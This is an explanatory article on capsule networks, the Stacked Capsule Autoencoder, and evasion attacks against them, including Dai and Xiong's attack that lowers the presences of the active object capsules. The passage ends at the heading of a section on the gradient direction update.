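# Evasion attacks on capsule networks and the security of Stacked Capsule Autoencoders

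## Capsule networks and evasion attacks

A capsule network is an image classifier that represents an object as an arrangement of parts. Its basic unit, the capsule, is a group of neurons that describes one part or object, including whether it is in the image and how it is positioned. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google Brain published the best-known versions in 2017 and 2018 as an alternative to the convolutional neural network (CNN), an image model that applies small filters across the whole image. In 2019, Kosiorek and colleagues introduced the Stacked Capsule Autoencoder (SCAE), which learns parts and objects without labels.

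An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. For images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. CNNs are very vulnerable to these attacks, and some of the researchers who developed capsules hoped that a classifier that explicitly represents parts and wholes would be less vulnerable.

### Parts, poses and the case against pooling

The pose of a part or object is its position, orientation, scale and shear relative to the viewer. Rotating a picture of a face by twenty degrees changes almost every pixel, but the nose keeps its place relative to the face. *Learning with Capsules*, a survey by De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022), lists among the premises of capsule research that a change of viewpoint has non-linear effects on pixel intensities but linear effects on the relation between part and object. The same matrix can therefore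 describe where a nose belongs on a face for every viewpoint.

CNNs have no comparable mechanism. A filter responds to its feature wherever the feature occurs, which handles shifts, and many CNNs then apply max-pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each small neighbourhood and discards its exact location. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, called max-pooling a "very primitive form of routing" because it lets a layer ignore all but the most active detector in each pool. They also objected that convolution builds in tolerance only to translation. To handle rotation, scale and shear, a designer must either copy the feature detectors across a grid that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, or enlarge the labelled training set at a similarly exponential rate.

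The survey illustrates the effect of losing pose information with the "Picasso problem". If the mouth, eyes and nose of a face are shuffled, a typical deep network still classifies the picture as a face because all the right parts are there. CNNs also rely on texture more than people do, and a standard CNN misclassifies an object that is given the texture of elephant skin. To fix this, Hinton and colleagues proposed keeping the pose. In their design, a capsule's activity varies with the viewpoint (equivariance), while the learned weights, which hold the relation of part to whole, stay fixed.

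### How a CapsNet reaches its answer

The three-layer network of Sabour and colleagues is the standard example of a CapsNet, a capsule network that uses routing to decide which parts belong to which object. They built it for MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits.

The first layer is an ordinary convolutional layer with 256 filters. A further convolution turns its output into the lowest-level capsules, called primary capsules. There are 32 types of primary capsule at each point of a 6 × 6 grid, or 1,152 capsules in total, and each is a vector of eight numbers. The top layer has ten digit capsules, one for each class, and each is a vector of sixteen numbers. The direction of a capsule's vector encodes properties such as pose, and its length represents the probability that the entity it represents is present.

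Information passes from primary to digit capsules by way of votes. A vote is a lower capsule's prediction of a higher capsule's output. Write $u_i$ for the output of primary capsule $i$ and $W_{ij}$ for the transformation matrix that training has produced for the pair $i, j$. The vote of capsule $i$ for digit capsule $j$ is then

$$\hat u_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i .$$

If a primary capsule represents a slanted stroke, its vote for the digit 7 predicts the position and orientation a 7 would need for that stroke to be its stem. Its vote for the digit 4 does the same for a 4. Each of the 1,152 primary capsules produces a vote for each of the ten digits, and most of these votes are irrelevant.

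Dynamic routing is the iterative procedure that sorts them out. Each pair of capsules has a running score $b_{ij}$, which starts at zero, and a softmax turns the scores of capsule $i$ into coupling weights that sum to 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})} .$$

At the outset every digit capsule thus receives a tenth of each primary capsule's vote. The total input to digit capsule $j$ is the weighted sum of its votes, $s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}$, and a squashing function turns this into the capsule's output:

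$$v_j = \frac{\lVert s_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\lVert s_j\rVert} .$$

The right-hand fraction keeps the direction of $s_j$, and the left-hand fraction sets the new length. An input of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, one of length 1 to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and one of length 3 to 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9. The new length is always below 1, so it can be treated as a probability.

The procedure then computes the agreement between each vote and the output it helped to produce, which is their scalar product. It adds this agreement to the running score, $b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat u_{j|i}\cdot v_j$, recomputes the coupling weights and repeats. If one primary capsule's vote for the 7 has an agreement of 2 with the 7 capsule and an agreement of 0 with the other nine capsules, the share of its output that goes to the 7 rises from 0.10 to about 0.45 in one pass. That pulls the 7 capsule's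 output further towards the vote, which makes their agreement larger in the next pass. Votes that agree with one another therefore gain weight, while stray votes lose it.

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour and colleagues recommended three routing passes. They found experimentally that after 500 rounds of training, the scores changed by only about 0.00001 on average by the fifth pass, and that extra passes tended to overfit the training data. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) later rewrote the routing loop in matrix form, as a kind of non-linear gradient method, to analyse its convergence.

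The prediction is the digit whose capsule has the longest output, and the ten capsules' lengths need not sum to 1. Training penalises each capsule separately so that an image of two overlapping digits can have two long capsules. The correct digit's capsule is penalised if its length falls below 0.9, and every other capsule if its length exceeds 0.1. A small decoder also learns to redraw the input from the sixteen numbers in the correct capsule's output, which encourages the network to encode features such as stroke thickness and skew in those numbers.

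In 2017 this worked well on small, clean images. The CapsNet had a test error of 0.25% on MNIST, against 0.39% for a CNN with four times as many parameters, and 5.2% against 8.1% on pairs of heavily overlapping digits. In a more direct test of pose, Sabour and colleagues trained a CapsNet and a CNN to the same accuracy (99.2%) on shifted digits, then tested both on digits with small rotations, scalings and shears that were absent from the training data. The CapsNet classified 79% correctly and the CNN 66%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ensemble of seven CapsNets had an error rate of 10.6%, roughly the same as the first CNNs tested on that dataset. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the varied backgrounds, since a capsule network does better when it can account for everything in the image.

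In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) gave each capsule a 4 × 4 pose matrix and a separate activation probability, so vector length no longer had to represent whether an entity was present. Their routing uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm to fit a Gaussian cluster to the votes for each higher-level capsule, which becomes active when its votes cluster tightly.

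### What an evasion attacker can do

In a poisoning attack on a machine-learning model, the adversary interferes with training, for instance by adding altered examples to the training data. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters only the inputs to a model that has already been trained. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks likewise assigns poisoning to the training stage and evasion to the deployment stage (NIST, 2025).

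Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) gave an early general treatment of evasion in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013 and dealt mainly with malware in PDF files. They treated evasion as an optimisation problem. The classifier computes a score $g(x)$, which is positive for malicious files. The attacker starts from a malicious sample $x^0$ and looks for the $x$ within a distance $d_{\max}$ of $x^0$ that minimises $g(x)$. Most later attacks on image classifiers also maximise or minimise some quantity while limiting how far the input may move.

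How easily an attacker can do this depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. In a black-box attack, the adversary lacks this access, but definitions differ on what they can still know or do. In NIST's definition, they can send queries to the model and read its answers. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), by Qin, Frosst, Hinton and colleagues, instead assumes that they know the architecture but not the parameters. Such an attacker trains a substitute model and attacks it, and the resulting images often fool the target model too.

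Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. Because the targeted goal is harder, success rates for the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable, even on the same model.

That leaves the size of the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to the image. Researchers measure it with a norm, usually on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For a perturbation $\delta$ with entries $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$, the two in common use are

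$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the L-infinity norm is its largest change to any single pixel value. They can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 for both. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm accurately measures what people see.

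### Three standard attacks

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed. Let $L(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss:

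$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The L-infinity norm of the change is at most $\varepsilon$ by construction. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired label $t$ and subtracts the step to lower the loss for $t$.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of such a crude step to the linearity of neural networks. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the sum grows by 7.84, although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range. Random noise of the same size has an expected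 effect of zero because its contributions cancel. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network one of 89.4%. In the best-known demonstration, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 changed a network's prediction from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%. FGSM is still a common baseline, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it alongside the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack.

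Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\!\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step takes it outside the limit. The attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface. The basic iterative method (BIM), which is also used in experiments on capsule networks, works in nearly the same way.

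Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. If they are right, surviving PGD is much stronger evidence of a model's robustness than surviving FGSM. However, they tested conventional networks, and it is an open question how far their findings apply to models with a routing loop.

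FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and maximise the damage. Carlini and Wagner turned this round and searched for the smallest perturbation that does the job. For a targeted attack under the L2 norm they minimise

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ is positive as long as the model prefers some other class to the target $t$ and drops to zero or below once $t$ wins. In their preferred version $f$ is the gap between the highest score of any other class and the score of $t$. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If it is too small, the attacker saves on distortion and never changes the label; if it is too large, the search rushes to change the label and wastes distortion. Carlini and Wagner found a good $c$ for each image by binary search, which makes the attack slow but strong.

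They first used it against defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on 100% of images. A low success rate in a robustness evaluation therefore shows only that the attack tested was weak against that defense, and a better attack may still exist.

CapsNets are open to all three methods. Hinton and colleagues train the transformation matrices by backpropagating through the unrolled routing iterations, and a white-box attacker can continue the same backpropagation to the input pixels.

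### Why proponents expected capsules to resist

One argument that capsule networks should resist evasion attacks rests on how capsules become active. Hinton and colleagues wrote that a unit in a standard network is activated by comparing a single incoming activity vector with a learned weight vector, whereas a capsule is activated by comparing several incoming pose predictions with one another. They called this high-dimensional coincidence filtering, because many parts must make the same prediction about the pose of the whole in many dimensions at once, and such a tight cluster is unlikely to arise by accident. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to small input changes that accumulate in a weighted sum, but such changes need not produce pose predictions that agree. Hinton and colleagues supported the idea with early tests in which their network withstood white-box FGSM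 and BIM attacks far better than a CNN, although it did not do noticeably better against adversarial images crafted on a separate CNN.

Proponents put more weight on a broader argument about human vision. An adversarial image looks unchanged to a person, but the network classifies it differently, so the network must be relying on something that people do not use. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues connect this to the texture bias of CNNs and say capsules are meant to align learned representations with human perception, which would make adversarial examples less effective. Qin and colleagues wanted networks to "make predictions based on the same properties of the image as people use". To make such a network classify a 7 as a 3, an attacker would have to make the image look like a 3, which a person would notice.

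Both arguments concern what happens after the parts have been extracted. Convolutional filters extract those parts, and Sabour and colleagues note that their primary capsule layer can be seen as a convolution layer with squashing as its non-linearity. An attacker who can shift the filter responses in a coordinated way also shifts the votes, and may be able to make the wrong votes agree.

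## How the Stacked Capsule Autoencoder recognises an image

The SCAE also goes from pixels to parts to objects, but it has no votes or routing loop. Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues (2019), in *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*, built it from two autoencoders, networks that learn by compressing their input and then rebuilding it. The part capsule autoencoder describes an image as a set of parts and redraws the pixels from them. The object capsule autoencoder describes those parts as a smaller set of objects and uses the objects to predict where the parts should be. A simple classifier, fitted afterwards, assigns a class based on which objects are present.

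Write $M$ for the number of part capsules and $K$ for the number of object capsules. The MNIST version has 24 of each.

### From pixels to parts

Given an MNIST image of a 7, a CNN with four convolutional layers produces 23 numbers for each part capsule $m$. Six are the pose $q_m$, because shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing a flat shape takes six parameters in all. One is the presence $d_m$. The other sixteen are attributes, which give the object stage further information about the part but are not used directly to redraw the image.

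Each part capsule can represent one particular part, at most once per image. Since that part could be anywhere in the image, the CNN computes a candidate set of the 23 numbers and an attention score at every position of a coarse grid. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the capsule's output is the weighted average of the candidates. When one position has by far the highest score, the output is close to the candidate at that position.

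Every part capsule also has a template $T_m$, a picture of 11 × 11 pixels that stays the same for all images once training is over. On MNIST the templates turn into pen strokes, so a 7 might need one for the bar and another for the stem. The decoder moves, turns and stretches each template according to its pose, which gives the transformed template $\hat T_m$, and lays all of them on one canvas. It then treats each pixel $x_{ij}$ as a mixture, meaning that any of the templates might have produced it, with different probabilities:

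$$p(x)=\prod_{i,j}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{m,ij}\;\mathcal N\!\big(x_{ij}\mid \hat T_{m,ij},\,\sigma^2\big),\qquad w_{m,ij}\propto d_m\, f\big(\hat T_{m,ij}\big).$$

The Gaussian term $\mathcal N$ is large when the template's value at that pixel is close to the image's. The weight $w$ depends on the part's presence and on $f$, a function of the template's brightness there, so a template has little influence where it is blank. If two equally bright strokes cover the same pixel and their presences are 0.9 and 0.3, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Training raises the likelihood $p(x)$, so the CNN learns to find poses and presences that reconstruct the image well.

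### From parts to objects

The object stage receives the pose, attributes and template of each part. It passes them to a Set Transformer, a network that combines the members of a set by attention and ignores their order. The part presences bias the attention so that absent parts have little effect.

The Set Transformer outputs the $K$ object capsules. Each consists of a presence probability $a_k$, a matrix $\mathrm{OV}_k$ that places the object relative to the viewer, and a vector of features. Each object capsule has its own small network, which uses these features to predict, for every part $m$, the probability $a_{k,m}$ that the part exists if the object does, a matrix $\mathrm{OP}_{k,m}$ that places the part within the object, and a standard deviation $\lambda_{k,m}$ for the prediction. Multiplying $\mathrm{OV}_k$ by $\mathrm{OP}_{k,m}$ gives $\mu_{k,m}$, the pose that object capsule $k$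 predicts for part $m$. For example, if the capsule for a 7 doubles the digit's size and shifts it by (3, 1), and the stem sits at (1, 2) in the digit's own coordinates, the predicted position of the stem is (5, 5).

The matrix $\mathrm{OP}_{k,m}$ is mostly constant. Kosiorek and colleagues add a component that varies with the image, so that a 7 can lean or bend, but they penalise this component heavily. An object capsule therefore has its own typical shape and cannot easily model several different objects.

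Several objects may predict the same part, so the decoder again uses a mixture, with a weight $\pi_{k,m}$ for object $k$'s prediction of part $m$:

$$p(q,d)=\prod_{m}\Big[\sum_{k}\pi_{k,m}\;\mathcal N\!\big(q_m\mid \mu_{k,m},\lambda_{k,m}\big)\Big]^{d_m},\qquad \pi_{k,m}=\frac{a_k\,a_{k,m}}{\sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_{i,j}} .$$

The bracketed term is large when an object that is probably present predicts a pose for part $m$ close to the part's actual pose. The exponent $d_m$ removes absent parts from the calculation, because a factor with $d_m = 0$ equals 1 whatever the objects predict.

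Kosiorek and colleagues tested whether a version of the object stage could work out which points belonged to the same shape. They gave it sets of up to eleven points, drawn from two squares and a triangle that they had scaled, rotated and shifted at random. Its error was always below 4%, while a baseline with the same encoder but no explicit part-whole geometry had an error of 26% at best. On clean toy data, the object capsules therefore capture how parts are arranged.

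### Why the SCAE needs no routing

A CapsNet needs routing because each part votes on the objects separately. The SCAE predicts parts from objects, and its object encoder processes all the parts together, so it can infer a set of objects in one forward pass.

Routing also makes the objects compete for parts, so that each part belongs to one object. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call this the single-parent assumption. The SCAE keeps the assumption in its decoder, a mixture model in which a single object produces each part. Gradients from the decoder train the Set Transformer to group parts accordingly. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (Sabour, 2025) describes the change as turning iterative refinement into the optimisation of autoencoders. The computationally intensive search happens during training, and the trained network only has to reproduce its results.

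The SCAE's one-pass inference saves time but loses some accuracy. Nazabal, Tsagkas and Williams (2022), in *Inference and Learning for Generative Capsule Models*, derived a routing procedure from an explicit probabilistic model of objects and parts and ran it separately on each scene. This procedure clearly outperformed the SCAE on point constellations like those above.

The change also weakens one of the arguments for robustness. Hinton and colleagues expected capsules to resist attack because an object's capsule became active only when many pose predictions coincided. The SCAE's encoder learns from examples which arrangements of parts indicate an object, and it need not check for such a coincidence in a new image. Kosiorek and colleagues also note that the model does not use the objects it finds to correct the poses or presences of the parts.

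### How sparsity ties capsules to classes

With the two likelihoods alone, training tends to go wrong in one of two ways. Either the model uses all its capsules for every image, or it settles on the same few whatever the image shows. In both cases the presences reveal little about the content. Kosiorek and colleagues therefore added losses on two measures of presence:

$$a_k^{\text{prior}}=a_k\max_m a_{k,m},\qquad a_{k,m}^{\text{posterior}}=a_k\,a_{k,m}\,\mathcal N\!\big(q_m\mid\mu_{k,m},\lambda_{k,m}\big).$$

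The prior presence is one number per object capsule, $K$ in all, and measures the encoder's confidence that the object is present. The posterior presence is a $K \times M$ table. It includes the Gaussian term, so entry $(k, m)$ is high only if part $m$ lies near where object capsule $k$ predicts it.

Let $B$ be the number of images in a training batch and $C$ the number of classes. Write $\hat u_b$ for the sum of the prior presences over all capsules for image $b$, and $u_k$ for the sum of capsule $k$'s prior presence over all images in the batch. The prior sparsity loss is

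$$\mathcal L_{\text{prior}}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big|\hat u_b-\frac KC\Big|+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|u_k-\frac BC\Big| .$$

The paper defines $u_k$ as an average over the batch, but the target $B/C$ fits only a total. For MNIST, with 24 object capsules, ten classes and batches of 128 images, the targets are 2.4 active capsules per image and 12.8 images per capsule, so each capsule should be active for about a tenth of the images.

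The posterior loss works with entropy, which is zero when one capsule has the whole of a total and highest when all capsules have equal shares:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{posterior}}=H_{\text{within}}-H_{\text{between}} .$$

$H_{\text{within}}$ is the entropy of the capsules' shares in explaining a single image, averaged over the batch, and $H_{\text{between}}$ is the entropy of their shares over the whole batch. Minimising $H_{\text{within}} - H_{\text{between}}$ means that few capsules explain any one image but all of them are used somewhere in the batch. With 24 capsules, the lowest possible value is −ln 24, or about −3.2. Training minimises a weighted sum of the negative log-likelihoods and these losses.

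None of these terms contains a class label, and a capsule could meet its quota by being active on a random tenth of the images. That would give a poor part likelihood, however, because a capsule has a nearly fixed shape and predicts parts best on images that share one arrangement of strokes, as images of the same digit usually do. One capsule might therefore come to represent sevens with a crossbar, and another sevens without one. Kosiorek and colleagues use more object capsules than classes to leave room for such variants. Training tends to link each capsule to one class but does not guarantee it.

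The sparsity losses strongly affected accuracy in tests on MNIST. The full model classified 97.0% of images correctly, averaged over ten runs. Accuracy was 96.7% without the posterior loss, 90.5% without the prior loss, and 63.0% without either, with large differences between runs.

Training also pushes the presences towards 0 or 1. A presence is the output of a sigmoid function, and Kosiorek and colleagues add random noise between −2 and 2 to the sigmoid's input during training. When the input is 0, the noise can move the presence anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88, which makes the reconstruction unreliable, but when the input is 5, the presence stays above 0.95. The network therefore learns to produce inputs far from zero, which makes the presences almost binary. Dai and Xiong (2020), in *An Evasion Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder*, rely on this pattern to identify the capsules that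 support an image's class.

### From presences to a label

The classifier's only input is a vector of $K$ presences. It can use the prior presences directly, or the posterior presences after summing each capsule's row of the table over the $M$ parts. Dai and Xiong attack both versions.

The standard classifier is k-means, which divides vectors into a chosen number of clusters and assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest centre. *Towards Robust Stacked Capsule Autoencoder with Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Dai and Xiong, 2022) describes running k-means on the presence vectors of the training images to produce ten unlabelled clusters. Bipartite matching then pairs clusters with class labels one to one, choosing the pairing that gives the fewest errors. A new image gets the label of the cluster whose centre is nearest to its presence vector.

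Suppose there were only four object capsules, with the centre for the digit 4 at (1, 1, 0, 0) and the centre for 9 at (1, 0, 1, 0). The first and last capsules don't affect the choice between these two digits. An image is classified as a 4 rather than a 9 if the second capsule's presence is greater than the third's.

Kosiorek and colleagues call this unsupervised classification because labels serve only to name the clusters. However, their procedure also uses the number of classes in the prior loss, and they chose the loss weights and other settings by the validation accuracy of a classifier that used labels.

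That labelled classifier is an optional replacement for k-means and leaves the capsules unchanged. It is a linear layer trained on the presence vectors, with $K \times 10$ weights and ten biases, or 250 parameters for MNIST.

For either classifier, the poses affect the label only through the presences. The reconstructed image does not affect the label, so even if the SCAE reconstructs an image of a 7 perfectly, the image is labelled 1 if its presence vector falls in the cluster for 1.

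### Where the model worked in 2019

Kosiorek and colleagues tested the SCAE on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They compared it with plain k-means and with IIC, a clustering method that maximises the mutual information between the cluster assignments of an image and an altered copy of it.

| Correctly classified, 2019 | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means without capsules | 53.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
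| SCAE, k-means and matching | 98.5% | 55.3% | 25.0% |
| SCAE, linear classifier | 98.9% | 67.3% | 33.5% |
| IIC | 98.4% | – | 57.6% |

Dai and Xiong give the SCAE's unsupervised accuracy on MNIST as 98.7%, compared with 98.5% in the table. This difference does not affect the attacks, and it is smaller than the gap between the table's figure and the 97.0% average from the tests of individual components.

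Researchers can learn little about capsules from attacking the model on CIFAR-10, because it misclassifies three out of four clean images and the capsules add only about four percentage points to the accuracy of plain k-means. On MNIST, the model labels nearly every clean image correctly, so errors after an attack are due to the attack. Its accuracy on SVHN lies between the two and varied by several percentage points between training runs.

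Kosiorek and colleagues suspected that fixed templates were too simple for real photographs. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they had already made the task easier by having the decoder redraw only an edge-filtered version of each image. Sabour, one of the SCAE's designers, later gave the model coloured or textured templates and a model of the background, then tested it on synthetic pictures of circles, squares and triangles. With four clusters, accuracy was 48% on plain backgrounds and 49% on photographic ones. The SCAE has to redraw the whole picture, and with textured objects and backgrounds its templates degenerated into blobs.

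Sabour then replaced the part stage with FlowCapsules, which learn parts from how regions move together in video, and trained SCAE object capsules on those parts. Accuracy rose to 79% on the plain backgrounds but only to 52% on the photographic ones. With 100 clusters, it rose from 59% to 99% on the plain backgrounds and from 51% to 74% on the photographic ones. Much of the trouble with harder images therefore starts in the part stage.

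Scale is another obstacle. Sabour points out that if each capsule is tied to one type of object, a thousand types require at least a thousand capsules per layer. Findings about the SCAE's security come from small images with few classes, so they can't safely be extended to large photographic datasets.

### Where a changed pixel can act

In the same thesis, Sabour lists inherent robustness to adversarial attacks as an advantage of capsule networks. In the SCAE, however, the classifier's entire input comes from one forward pass through differentiable networks, and an attacker can interfere at several points.

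The first stage, the part CNN, is an ordinary convolutional network with the weaknesses that Goodfellow and colleagues described. An attacker can also exploit its attention step. For example, if two positions have attention scores of 3 and 1 for the same part, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Lowering the first score by 1 and raising the second by 1 makes the weights equal. The capsule's pose is then the average of the two candidate poses, which may place the part where the image has no stroke.

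Errors in the parts go into the Set Transformer. Every object capsule depends on the whole list of parts, so small shifts in many poses can add up, and a part whose presence has dropped loses its influence on the grouping. To keep training stable, Kosiorek and colleagues' training code blocks the gradients from the object stage to the parts, except through the sixteen attributes. The block does not affect the forward pass, but if an attacker computes gradients through this stage without removing it, the result will miss every route through the poses and part presences.

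The object presences are a more direct target, because the label depends only on them. The prior presence is a product, so an attacker can lower it by reducing either the capsule's own probability or its highest part probability. The training noise gives some protection, since a capsule with a sigmoid input of 5 still has a presence of 0.95 when that input falls by 2. But an attacker can push the input steadily in one direction, unlike the random noise.

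The clean training images determine the cluster centres, and therefore the boundaries between clusters. K-means always assigns an image to the nearest centre, however far away it is, so even an image in which the SCAE finds no objects, with every presence at zero, gets a digit as its label.

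## How a perturbation suppresses the object capsules

The SCAE's label depends only on the object presences, so Dai and Xiong's attack finds the object capsules that are active on the clean image and alters the pixels until those capsules' presences fall. *An Adversarial Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder* (Dai and Xiong, 2020), the first version of the work, gave one algorithm for computing the perturbation. The 2022 journal version gives three, all built on the same objective.

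### The ideal problem

Write $E(x)$ for the vector of $K$ object presences that the SCAE computes for image $x$, and $C$ for the k-means classifier that turns this vector into a label. The attacker would like to find the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad C\big(E(x+\delta)\big)\neq C\big(E(x)\big),\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

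The second condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. The attack is untargeted, so any other cluster will do. It compares the new label with the model's label for the clean image, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true class. If the model had misclassified the clean image, a "successful" attack could therefore correct the mistake. In their later experiments, Dai and Xiong avoided this by attacking only images that the model had classified correctly.

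Gradient descent can't solve this problem directly. The output of $C$ is a cluster number, and a tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves it the same. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the output jumps at the boundary between two clusters.

Carlini and Wagner avoided the same difficulty in ordinary networks by using their function of the logits, the class scores that a network computes just before its final probabilities. An SCAE with a k-means classifier has no logits. An attacker who knew the cluster centres could build a similar function from the distances to them, but Dai and Xiong chose a substitute that uses only the presences. They point out that the attacker then doesn't need to know how the classifier is designed.

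### The active set and the suppression objective

The attack begins by running the clean image through the SCAE and averaging the $K$ presences. The active set $S$ contains every object capsule whose presence is above this average:

$$S=\Big\{\,i \;:\; E(x)_i>\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}E(x)_j\Big\}.$$

The attacker then looks for a perturbation that lowers the summed presence of these capsules:

$$f(x+\delta)=\sum_{i\in S}E(x+\delta)_i .$$

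The attacker computes $S$ only once, on the clean image, so any other capsule that becomes active during the attack does not affect $f$.

The average works as a threshold because the presences of a trained SCAE are sparse and nearly binary. Suppose that two of 24 capsules have a presence of 0.95 and the rest have 0.03. The average is about 0.11, so $S$ consists of the two active capsules. However, this threshold is low enough that a capsule with a presence of 0.15 would also enter $S$. Such a capsule adds little to the sum but can have a large effect on the gradient, because the slope of a sigmoid with output $a$ is $a(1-a)$, which is about 0.13 at $a = 0.15$ and 0.05 at $a = 0.95$. The first steps of an attack may therefore mostly lower the presence of this weak capsule rather than those of the two active ones.

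Sparsity also explains why lowering $f$ tends to change the label. Let $e$ be the presence vector of an image, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the centres of clusters A and B. Expanding the squared distances shows that $e$ is nearer to $c_A$ than to $c_B$ when

$$(c_A-c_B)\cdot e \;>\; \tfrac12\big(\lVert c_A\rVert^2-\lVert c_B\rVert^2\big).$$

Choosing between two clusters thus means comparing a weighted sum of presences with a threshold. Each capsule's weight is its typical presence in A minus its typical presence in B. If different classes activate different capsules, the weights are close to 1 for the capsules of A, −1 for those of B, and 0 for the others. The active set $S$ of an image in cluster A contains the capsules of A, so each unit of presence that the attacker removes from $S$ lowers the weighted sum by nearly one unit. The attacker does not need to know the cluster centres to do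 this.

Kosiorek and colleagues provide some evidence for this account. They projected the presence vectors of 10,000 MNIST digits onto a plane and found tight clusters that mostly matched the digit classes, with wide gaps between them. The clusters suggest that images of one digit share their active capsules, as the attack requires, but the gaps mean the attacker has to move the presences a long way.

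Computing $f$ and its gradient requires neither a class label nor a derivative through k-means. The attack uses the classifier only to check whether the label of each candidate image has changed. The attacker therefore needs white-box access to the SCAE but only the predicted labels from the classifier.

The attack works the same way on posterior presences. Because these also depend on how well the parts fit the object capsule's predictions, the attacker can lower them by shifting parts slightly out of place, even if the capsule's own probability stays high.

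### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. An SCAE has five object capsules, and its classifier has two clusters with these centres:

- A: (0.95, 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05)
- B: (0.05, 0.05, 0.90, 0.05, 0.05)

A clean image has the presences (0.97, 0.91, 0.05, 0.03, 0.04). Their average is 0.40, so $S$ consists of the first two capsules, and $f$ = 0.97 + 0.91 = 1.88. Suppose the attacker lowers these two presences and the other three stay the same.

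| Presences of the first two capsules | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.91 (clean image) | 0.001 | 2.309 | A |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.363 | 1.128 | A |
| 0.30, 0.20 | 0.913 | 0.808 | B |

Halving the presences does not change the label, because the vector is still much nearer to A. Lowering them to 0.30 and 0.20 changes the label to B, although the presence of B's capsule is still 0.05. The vector now resembles neither cluster, but it is slightly closer to B.

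With these centres, the general rule says that the label is A as long as

$$0.90\,e_1+0.85\,e_2-0.85\,e_3>0.45 .$$

The fourth and fifth capsules do not affect the label because their typical presence is the same in both clusters. If the attacker lowers the first two presences equally, the label changes when both reach about 0.28, so they do not have to reach zero.

When all presences are near zero, the image is assigned to the cluster whose centre is closest to the origin, which is usually the cluster with the least total presence, so the attacker does not choose the cluster. In the example, B has one active capsule and A has two, so an image with no active capsules is assigned to B.

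### Gradient direction update (GDU)

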